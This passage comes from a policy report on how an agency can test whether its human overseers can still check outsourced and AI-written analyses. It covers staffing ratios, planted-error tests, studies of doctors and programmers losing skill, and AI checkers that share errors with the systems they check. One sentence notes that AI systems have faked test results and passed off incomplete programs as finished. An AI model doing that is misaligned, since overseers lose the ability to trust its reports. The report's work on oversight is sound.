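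In the opposite case, where the ratio falls but the catch rate holds, both measures may be accurate. The remaining overseers can still do the job, but perhaps only by working unrecorded overtime, as some staff at British Energy did. The catch rate is the better measure of this year's oversight, but the ratio may better predict next year's.

An audit can also find nothing wrong in a year when overseers reproduce only 9 of 20 analyses. The agency should trust the reproduction test over the audit, once the organizer has ruled out missing files and mistakes by the consultancy. Signed reviews and valid qualifications are weak evidence of skill, as the US Navy found when it tested its qualified officers. But a low score shows only that staff cannot redo the work. If they can still name the assumptions that matter most, the agency can probably still challenge the consultancy, though it may struggle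 to train new staff to replace them.

Good team scores are misleading if they depend on one person. Suppose the agency runs ten team drills and passes nine. All 20 overseers take part at least once, but the agency's best forecaster is on all nine teams that pass and not on the one that fails. The agency should give that failure more weight than the nine passes and run the next few drills without her to check whether it was bad luck. Until then, it should assume that it depends on her.

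The NRC foresaw part of this problem. A company could coach one team through "dress rehearsals" and use that team every year, so the NRC added a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill or real emergency in the past eight quarters. Below 80% is White and below 60% is Yellow. The NRC had no past data for setting these limits, and some inspectors thought 80% was too low to be meaningful. The flood agency would be Green on both indicators, with 90% of drills passed and 100% of staff taking part, so it also needs to look at scores without its strongest performer.

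### Which indicator could have moved first

The three cases from earlier sections suggest different early warnings.

| Case | Indicator that could have moved first | Whether anyone was collecting it |
|---|---|---|
| British Energy | Number of subjects with one employed expert or none | Partly; the Scottish company had a register, but the English company had never defined the skills it had to keep |
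| US Navy | First-attempt scores of newly qualified officers on a common ship-handling test | No; captains used their own judgement |
| Columbia | How often the assigned engineer had used the Crater formula | Only indirectly; Boeing had certified him, although he had used it only twice before |

Such a table is easy to fill in once the outcome is known. People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Inquiries add to the problem because they investigate organizations that failed and rarely those that stayed competent.

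Suppose that 200 agencies outsource similar work and 10 of them lose their oversight competence. Eight of those 10 had come to depend on a single expert, but so had 57 of the other 190. An inquiry into the failures would find this warning sign in 8 of 10 cases and might call it obvious. Of the 65 agencies that had the sign, though, 57 (88%) kept their competence. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones.

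The sign is still useful in this example, because 12% of the agencies with it lost their competence, compared with 1.5% of those without it. That would justify testing the staff directly, but it would be weak grounds for cancelling a contract. For the same reason, a White result in the flood agency's plan leads first to another test.

The NRC partly avoided this bias when it chose its indicators, because it compared them across 17 reactors it had already rated, including three superior and four average ones. The indicators generally distinguished the superior reactors from the poor ones but were worse at identifying average ones. Some poorly rated plants had problems, such as design faults, for which no valid indicator existed. The NRC also dropped a proposed indicator, how often safety systems had started up, because it did not separate good plants from bad ones or add new information. An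 inquiry into a single accident could not have shown this. But the comparison used past ratings and past data, so it was an easier test than predicting which plants would decline next.

### Who should do the measuring

Line managers can test their staff often and know which work is difficult. But they may lose money or reputation over a poor score, and they can raise scores by choosing easy tasks or marking generously. The NRC accepts some of this risk by letting companies largely assess their own drills and report the results, while its inspectors check how well they do so. The industry also helped write the counting rules in NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which an NEI task force originally developed with NRC staff. Companies are probably more willing to follow rules that they helped write, but they also have an interest in what counts as a failure.

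An internal oversight unit that doesn't report to those managers is better placed to run the tests that trigger action. The Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2024), a British nuclear guide, recommends a written mandate endorsed at the most senior level, for example by the chair of the board or the chief executive. The unit should have authority to go anywhere and look at anything, including the work of less independent checkers, and a way to raise concerns outside its own chain of management. At the flood agency, such a unit would draw the samples, keep the register of planted errors and send the scores to the board, while managers ran drills for practice. The unit could lose expertise too, so the ministry should occasionally have an outside specialist mark some of the same tests.

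A regulator is more independent still and may be able to enforce a halt. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can order a British nuclear licence holder to stop a change to its structure or resources, and the company then needs ONR's consent to restart it. Most organizations that buy analysis have no regulator with that power. A ministry could get some of the same effect by funding the agency only if it follows its response plan.

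### When a score becomes a target

Once people have a reason to raise a score, it becomes less reliable as a measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The incentive can also change behaviour in dangerous ways. One NRC indicator counts unplanned reactor shutdowns, including those that operators start by hand. Some industry representatives warned that counting these might make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. The NRC tried a replacement for six months, but concluded that it would probably miss some shutdowns and kept the original.

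Companies can also raise the drill indicator by holding more drills. A plant with 105 successes in 120 opportunities scores 87.5%, which is White. If its staff then succeed at all 40 opportunities in added drills, the score rises to 145 ÷ 160 = 90.6%, which is Green. The NRC considered limiting how many opportunities could count, but decided that the extra practice was an advantage. That decision is reasonable as long as the new drills are as difficult as the old ones.

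The flood agency's managers could raise the catch rate by coaching overseers on familiar errors. Hidden errors would help to reveal this, because the score on open errors would rise while the score on hidden ones stayed flat, but with 12 errors a year the difference would take several years to see. The agency should not tie managers' bonuses to any of these scores or set targets for activity, such as hours of training. The NRC rejected emergency training as an indicator because completing it does not ensure good performance.

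People also need a reason to report their own mistakes. In May the NRC (2026) stopped moving plants out of Column 1 for White findings that the company identifies itself. The flood agency could similarly exclude an overseer's self-reported miss from its triggers, unless the error was dangerous, and still investigate the cause.

### What the tests cost and when to do fewer

The reproduction test, four drills and the open planted-error test would take up to 1,130 staff hours a year at the flood agency, about 5% of its overseers' available time or slightly less than one full-time overseer. This excludes organizers, people to write the errors and outside reviewers. Organizers may be the largest expense, since Hundl and colleagues estimated that a programme of hidden tests like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff. A smaller agency could start with headcounts and the dates when people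 last did the work, which take little effort to collect, and test only the subjects that look weakest.

After several good years, someone will suggest testing less. The NRC did something similar on 25 March 2026, when it voted to adopt a leaner reactor oversight process. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) attributes the change partly to improved industry performance, along with new technology and directions from Congress and the president. Together with earlier changes and proposed security changes, the new process cuts routine inspection hours by 38%. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* gives the staff's estimate of the drop, from 2,018 annualized hours to 1,245.

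The NRC argued that some inspections took significant resources but produced few findings or safety benefits. The inspections may have found little because the plants are safe, but they may also have helped keep the plants safe, and inspectors who are losing skill would report fewer findings too. The commissioners told NRC staff to assess the combined effects of the changes, with a target completion date of December 2028.

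If the flood agency cuts its tests, it should still test each critical skill directly at least once a year and decide beforehand what score would lead it to restore the full programme. It should also cut the subjects one at a time, so that it can compare the scores of overseers it tests less often with those of overseers it still tests in full.

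## Staffing, audits and redone work when AI does the work

Suppose the national flood agency ends its contract with the consultancy and has an AI system write the flood analyses. An extra analysis now costs so little that the agency's planners ask for 500 a year, up from 240, so each of the 20 overseers has 25 to check, up from 12. Without the consultancy's 100 engineers, the staffing ratio becomes 20 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Contract spending per overseer falls from £3 million to almost nothing, wrongly suggesting a lighter workload.

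### Volume to check per reviewer

A staffing count that still works when no contractor staff are left is the review load:

review load = items to check ÷ people who check them

Software companies have good data on how work is checked because their systems log every proposed code change, called a pull request, and every review. A colleague normally reads each change before developers merge it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of changes written per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3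 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then AI tools had written about 90% of the changes.

AI may not have caused the whole increase, since developers chose when to start using it and other things changed at the company. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI caused a 1.46-fold increase. But reviewers have to deal with all the extra changes, whatever caused them.

Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a month to read 20 changes, or 30 minutes each. At 2.09 times the volume, there are about 42 changes, and each gets about 14 minutes. The median length of a change at this company also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the time per line of a typical change would drop from 51 seconds to 14. The ten hours are invented, but the measured increase in load was similar. The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 and its pool of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about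 twice as many changes.

The company kept up by reviewing differently:

| Share of all changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes the company used to handle, it now handles 310. People used to comment on 39 of the 100 and now comment on about 65 of the 310. There are 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each one comments on roughly as many changes as before. Most of the additional changes are either approved without comment or not read by anyone. Unread changes rose from 11 to about 99.

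An organization that tracked only the load per reviewer would learn that its reviewers were stretched, but not what they had stopped doing. It should therefore also record the share of items that a person read and the share on which a person wrote something. Both figures have to exclude automated accounts, which made about 38% of the review entries at this company. Otherwise, coverage would seem to improve while people were reading less.

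Two surveys suggest that the company is not unusual. Most code reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported having more changes to review and said that low-effort AI-written changes from newcomers put pressure on them. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that the extra burden can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. These are self-reports, but they are consistent with the company's logs.

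Like any headcount, review load cannot show whether 30 minutes is enough, or whether the reviewer would recognize an error given a whole day.

### What flat revert rates leave open

The company's usual signs of quality hardly changed. Developers still merged most proposed changes, although the share fell from 91% to 85%. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. A manager could reasonably ask whether the reviews people had stopped doing were needed.

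Developers can revert a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault, so the number of reverts has the same weakness as the regional flood agency's count of reported faults. If reviewers let through twice as many faulty changes, but people notice half as large a share of them because they now read less of the code, the number of reverts stays the same.

The company also had more reverts, even though they were a smaller share of all changes. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all changes rose 1.8 times. The revert rate does not count faults that developers repair with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Changes that fixed bugs rose 2.6 times per developer, but without records of what each fix was for, the researchers could not tell whether developers were clearing up old faults or repairing new ones.

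The researchers found that developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change. But some faults take longer to appear. One that matters only under heavy load or after a later redesign could stay hidden for months.

The researchers claim only that their data are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that seems right. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, so people were not simply approving them. The company would need to plant errors to find out whether its reviewers still catch faults.

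### A baseline of checking skills

Once an AI system writes the analyses, a baseline drawn from the staff's current duties would record that they approve analyses and little else. A baseline of checking skills should cover what the agency must still be able to decide:

| Activity | What at least two overseers must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Set the task | State what the analysis must cover, including facts missing from the AI system's data, such as a recent embankment repair |
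| Choose what to check | Rank analyses by the harm an error would do and know which errors this system tends to make |
| Check the evidence | Trace a figure back to its measurement, and confirm that a test or source exists and supports the claim |
| Question the result | Name the assumptions that matter most and estimate the answer by hand |
| Reject or take over | Refuse the analysis and produce a usable one without AI |

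The baseline also has to specify how deeply overseers must understand the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) offers a scale for people who use AI to develop AI. Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of finished work and have the people responsible explain it without AI assistance, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If their understanding fell short, they would stop work on it until they understood it well enough.

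The people responsible would need a deep understanding of the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done, and good familiarity with the main findings and their analysis. The standard is much lower for the inner workings of an AI model, since nobody in the industry can fully explain those. At the flood agency, an overseer would need to know which data and steps led to a water level of 4.2 metres, but not why the AI system chose them.

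Bodkin and colleagues would pass a team if its members together understand every key part. This standard is realistic for large projects, but a team could pass because one person explained everything. The agency should record who answered each question and, where only one person could explain a part, treat it like any other case of relying on a single expert.

An auditor also has to be more suspicious of written evidence. An overseer's comments on a recent report were good evidence when the consultancy was the only other author, but now the overseer may have asked an AI tool to write them. A conversation without the tool is harder to fake. For each skill, the register should also record when the person last did the work and when they last did it without AI, because the first date can be last week and the second six years ago. An entry for knowing the AI system's typical errors should lapse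 whenever the agency moves to a new model, which may make different errors.

Records of human approval cannot replace any of this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. Under Anthropic's definition, a person still supervises, corrects and approves that work, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require that person to understand it.

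### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Three articles of the EU's AI Act concern the competence of people who use or oversee AI. Article 4 covers every organization that provides an AI system or uses one professionally. It originally required them to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. A regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI replaced that requirement, effective 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. Organizations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level of it for any individual. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old and new wording together.

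The flood agency could probably comply by giving its overseers a suitable course, even if some of them learned little. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that staff need no certificate. It recommends keeping records of training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. AI literacy is also narrower than oversight competence. It covers the risks and opportunities of AI, and someone could know a great deal about both without knowing that survey heights are often wrong.

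Articles 14 and 26 require more, but only for systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 mainly covers design. The system must allow the people who oversee it to understand its capabilities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence.

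Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the final text delays these high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028. The compromise text summarized in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* set the dates at 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An AI system that writes flood analyses might not be on the list, in which case only Article 4 would apply to the agency's overseers.

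None of the three articles requires an organization to test whether its overseers can find errors. *Article 4*, a set of questions and answers from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, says that Article 4 does not require organizations to measure what employees know. The document describes the article's old wording, and the new wording requires less. Article 26 comes closest to requiring a test, because a regulator could ask after an accident how the organization knew that its overseers had the "necessary competence". Until a regulator asks, the organization can choose its own evidence, and a training certificate is the easiest to produce.

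The law could require more, as it does of American reactor operators, who must pass an operating test every year. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that rules on human oversight should require people to show that they can override a system. The think tank interface wants organizations to measure AI skills according to each person's role, and reports that there is no published evidence that any literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires. Developers of the most advanced AI face no stricter standard. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance regime that makes further development depend on evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building.

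### Work that people can redo, verify or only judge

A reproduction test still works if the AI's task is one that overseers can redo in a few days, such as estimating the water level on one stretch of river. The agency has to ban AI tools during the test so that it measures the overseers' skill and not a second AI system's.

For some tasks, checking an answer takes much less work than producing it. A mathematician may need months to find a proof, but a program can check every step in far less time if the proof is in a form that software can read. Programmers can similarly run tests on code that would take them weeks to write. An organization would waste its experts' time by having them redo such work from scratch.

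Overseers still need their skill, but they use it to decide what to verify. A program might prove that every embankment in a list is higher than the predicted flood, and the proof would be valid even if the list left out three embankments. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If none of them includes an embankment with a missing height, a program that treats the missing figure as 100 metres will pass. AI systems have also faked test results and handed in incomplete programs as finished, so an overseer should write some of the tests, or at least read them. Auditors should ask who can identify what a proof or a set of tests leaves out.

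Redoing the work becomes less practical as AI takes on longer tasks. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a later correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it put a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

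Those figures also give a rough estimate of the time needed to redo the work. In the 750 hours the flood agency set aside for its reproduction test, its staff could redo about 140 tasks of 320 minutes, but only 46 tasks of 16 hours. A flood analysis is a different kind of task from those METR uses, so the exact numbers would not carry over. Longer tasks would probably still mean a smaller sample, though, which makes a decline in skill harder to see. The agency could have overseers redo one randomly chosen step of each long task, which takes less time but misses errors in how the steps fit together.

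Other work takes too long to redo and has no test that settles whether it is right. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows what checking such work can take. The team gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of credit for each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a major conference.

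They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but drew conclusions that their evidence did not support. One agent tested a few possible signals, found they failed, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the expert called a "proof by example" fallacy. Repeating one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

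Rerunning the work would not have exposed these problems. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agent supplied a script that reproduced every result in its paper, so an overseer could have matched the numbers exactly and still approved bad research.

Each expert had spent months on the same question, an advantage few overseers have. Grading a paper in such depth still takes days, so the researchers could study only two. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But using less specialized reviewers has serious problems too. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

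Expert checking takes days instead of the months needed to redo the work, so an organization may reasonably rely on expert judgement for its most important open-ended work. But these experts learned to judge such research by doing it, and no reproduction test would show that staff were losing that experience. The organization could reserve a few open-ended projects for its own staff each year and compare their answers with the AI's.

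### A second AI as the checker

Many organizations use AI to check work when there is more of it than people can read. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff had no real choice but to have another copy of the company's Astra model read the first one's output. AI review can find real faults quickly, and developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reported that it helped with quality and speed. But developers who used it were no less likely than those who didn't to struggle with the volume and pace of reviews.

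An AI checker also makes staff skill harder to measure. Suppose the flood agency plants 40 errors and its AI checker flags 36 of them. The overseers confirm all 36, and the agency reports a catch rate of 90%. Without the checker, the overseers might have found 20. The 90% is a fair measure of how well people and software work together, but it doesn't measure the overseers' own skill. Hiring a second consultancy to redo the work wouldn't measure it either. The agency should record how many errors the overseers found before they saw the checker's results.

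Even for an organization that cares mainly about catching errors, the overseers' own score still matters when the combined score is good. One reason is that someone has to decide what to do when AI checkers disagree or raise a long list of problems. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did this badly. They sent their drafts to several AI reviewers and gave too much weight to a lenient one that recommended accepting early versions. The AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts but mixed the most damaging ones with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers when they should have changed their approach.

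The experiment cannot show how accurate the AI reviewers were. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and the experts rejected both papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. To distinguish good judgement from blanket rejection, the researchers would have needed to include some good papers, just as a planted-error test needs to include some sound reports.

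An AI checker may also share the first system's errors, because the two may be copies of the same model or trained on much of the same text, and they often work from the same specification and data. Suppose the flood agency's AI system makes 100 errors a year. A checker that catches 90% of them would leave 10. But if 30 of the 100 come from a misreading of the specification that the checker shares, it will miss those 30 and catch 63 of the other 70, leaving 37. A test with planted errors might still show a 90% catch rate, because a person wrote the planted errors and they may not resemble the shared ones.

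How often AI systems share errors depends on the systems and the task, so the agency has to measure this for its own. Choosing a checker from a different developer may help, but both systems would still read the same wrong embankment height. The agency can measure shared errors by having overseers check, without AI, a random sample of the analyses that the checker has passed. If 37 errors remain among the year's 500 analyses, a sample of 40 would contain about three on average, compared with fewer than one if only 10 remain. With numbers that small, the agency would need several years of samples to be confident in the result. It would also need overseers who can still find such errors without AI.

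## Skill tests for people who check AI work

Researchers have begun to test whether people who work with AI can still work well without it. Most of the evidence concerns doctors and programmers, not people who check analyses, but an organization could use the same methods on its own overseers.

### Doctors on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen during the exam. The doctor's job is then much like an overseer's, because the doctor judges each mark and is responsible for any growths the system misses.

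In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. This let the researchers compare the same doctors' work without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

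Before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and the rate fell at all four clinics.

The detection rate has the same weakness as the flood agency's count of reported faults, because it depends on the patients as well as the doctors:

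detection rate = share of patients with an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

Suppose that half of the earlier patients had an adenoma and the doctors found one in 57% of those patients, for a detection rate of about 28.4%. Among later patients, the rate would fall to about 22.4% if the doctors found adenomas in only 45% of the patients who had them, or if the doctors were as good as ever but only 39% of the patients had an adenoma.

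The mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But the records lacked a reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients, so the researchers could not fully adjust for differences in why patients came. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may have looked for less time.

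The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops. Regression to the mean could explain part of this, since a clinic with an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three. It is a weaker explanation for the drop across all four clinics, because nobody chose them for their high rates.

When the system was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That is more than they found without it in the same months, but less than the 28.4% they had found before it arrived, although the second difference could be chance. Both later rates would be lower than the earlier one if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had begun to look less carefully every day.

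In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identified direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. The review lists changes over time, changes in the patients and seasonal differences as other possible explanations.

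A Norwegian trial has since reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across:

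| Group | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. However, the experienced doctors' result is uncertain enough to allow a drop to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also did no better with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked using it. Doctors who hardly relied on the system would have had little reason to lose skill.

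The Polish doctors were also tested while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors were tested after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear after people stop using AI. The Norwegian doctors were also meant to do at least 100 colonoscopies each in the last phase, and that practice could have restored a skill that had begun to fade.

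Both results could therefore be right. Doctors working without AI may look less carefully if they expect to have it back the next day, and look properly again once they know it isn't coming back. Budzyń and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that doctors who over-rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Overseers like this would have kept their skill but lost the habit of using it. An unaided drill would miss that problem, but planting hidden errors could detect it.

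### Programmers who learned with an AI assistant

The colonoscopy doctors in Poland learned their skill long before they had AI. Newer overseers may have AI from their first day, so the organization also needs to know whether they learn to find errors at all.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment with 52 programmers who had never used a particular code library, a collection of ready-made code for other programs to use. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. The researchers randomly chose half of the programmers to receive an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with the new library, then took a quiz without AI.

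The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 ÷ 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors, typically three during the tasks compared with one for those with AI, and had to fix them on their own.

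How people used the assistant seemed to affect their scores. Four programmers had it write all their code and scored 39% on average. Two others also had it write their code, but then asked questions until they understood it, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway.

The trial cannot show that anyone lost a skill, though Goedecke notes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes you slower and dumber. The programmers were no worse at anything they already knew. They learned less about one library in about an hour, and the trial did not test what they remembered months later. It also did not compare AI with help from a colleague, who might have taught them more or simply done the work for them.

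Even so, the debugging questions come closer than anything else in these studies to testing whether people who use AI can find errors. None of the researchers planted known errors in AI-written work and compared how many the same reviewers caught before and after months of AI use. An organization that wants to know how well its overseers still catch errors therefore has to run that test itself.

### Why reviewers' own opinions are not enough

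Asking overseers whether AI has affected their skills would be much cheaper than testing them, but two trials by METR (2026) show why relying on their answers is risky. In both, experienced software developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for.

The first trial ran from February to June 2025 and, according to Fortune, included 16 developers. They expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their task time by 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

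That result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI tools. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, although both results could be due to chance. METR believes the true saving was probably larger. The first trial is still a warning about self-assessment, because the developers misjudged whether AI made them faster or slower, even though time is easy to measure. An overseer has no similarly direct way to measure the errors they miss.

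METR also had trouble finding people to compare. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

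METR called its estimates unreliable because the missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helped most. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that METR instead published a survey in May 2026. METR says it is optimistic that carefully chosen questions could be useful, particularly alongside studies of how people spend their time, but acknowledges that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

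A voluntary unaided drill could be biased in the same way, because the overseers who refuse to work without AI may be the ones who have lost the most skill. The longer an organization waits, the fewer people it will have who are willing or able to work unaided. METR's ideas for improving its own trials include fixed tasks and shorter, more intensive experiments. An employer can do both more easily than METR, since it can set the tasks and run the tests during paid working hours.

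### A test plan for the flood agency

Suppose a national flood agency will start using AI-written analyses in January. It begins testing its 20 overseers the previous July to get baseline scores from before the change. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used a short version of this design in an experiment with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles without AI, then with the option of asking for AI help, then without it again, so the researchers could compare each person's scores from before and after. The findings suggest that people improved less when AI replaced their own reasoning.

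In the unaided task, each overseer has three hours to estimate a water level from raw data without AI, and repeats this every three months. Someone has to supervise, because people asked not to use AI often use it anyway. In an early pilot for the Shen and Tamkin trial, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it. After the researchers gave stricter warnings, about 25% still did. They solved the problem by switching to a different recruitment platform and checking participants' screen recordings.

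**Planted errors.** In the same week, each overseer takes the open planted-error test described earlier, with seven extracts that contain a known error and seven sound ones. The errors should resemble those the AI system makes. Before January, the agency can collect examples by having the system redo 50 old analyses whose answers the agency has already confirmed. Some extracts should be the system's faulty text, unaltered. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reviews research finding that people take fluent writing and citations as signs of accuracy, so a clumsily written error would be too easy to find.

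**False alarms.** The organizer also counts how many of the seven sound extracts each overseer rejects, to tell weaker judgement from reluctance to object.

For comparison, the agency randomly divides the overseers in January into two groups of ten, each with the same mix of former modellers and newer recruits. One group spends all its time checking AI-written analyses, while the other spends half its time doing analyses without AI. The agency can promise to swap the groups after a year so that the second group doesn't feel left behind. The swap would also show whether the first group recovers any lost skill with practice, as the Norwegian doctors may have done.

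Each round takes ten hours per person, so four rounds a year take 800 hours, or about 3% of the overseers' available time. The agency should also keep hiding a few errors in ordinary work.

If overseers write down a rough estimate before they open each AI analysis, the agency gets extra evidence with almost no extra work, because the estimates form an ongoing record of what each overseer could work out alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi) recommends this practice mainly because people who see the AI's answer first tend to drift towards it.

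Judging the quality of finished analyses can't replace any of these tests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a programming contest website, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI even though only one is learning from it. Its results are consistent with the idea that contests that ban AI can reveal the difference.

### What the results would mean

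Here are some invented results, with two rounds of tests before January and two in the second half of the following year:

| Group | Errors caught before AI | Errors caught with a year of AI use | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks AI analyses full time | 112 of 140 (80%) | 91 of 140 (65%) | −15 points |
| Does half its work without AI | 109 of 140 (78%) | 108 of 140 (77%) | −1 point |

The extracts in the later rounds might have been harder than the earlier ones. But both groups reviewed the same extracts, so harder ones should have lowered both scores. The agency can subtract one change from the other:

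effect of heavier AI use = (65 − 80) − (77 − 78) = −14 points

With so few attempts, the confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a loss of about 28 points, even if each attempt is treated as independent. The agency therefore has good reason to give the first group more practice without AI, but not to tell its board that AI caused a loss of exactly 14 points.

Other combinations of results would call for different responses:

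| Result | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Only the full-time checkers get worse at finding planted errors | Heavier AI use is wearing down their skill | Give them regular work without AI |
| Both groups get worse by the same amount | Harder extracts, a heavier workload or AI use in both groups | Repeat the test with some of the old extracts |
| Scores on the test extracts hold, but overseers miss hidden errors in ordinary work | Overseers can find errors but have stopped looking | Reduce the number of analyses each person checks |
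| Unaided estimates get worse, but overseers still find planted errors | Overseers can check the work but may not be able to take it over | Decide who would do the work if the AI system failed |
| Nothing gets worse | There is probably no large loss, but a small one could go unnoticed | Keep testing and combine several years' results |

The second row is the hardest to interpret. If half a year of light AI use were enough to weaken overseers' skills, both groups might decline together and the comparison would not show the decline. An agency that could keep two or three overseers off AI work entirely would have a better comparison, although such a small group would give noisy results.

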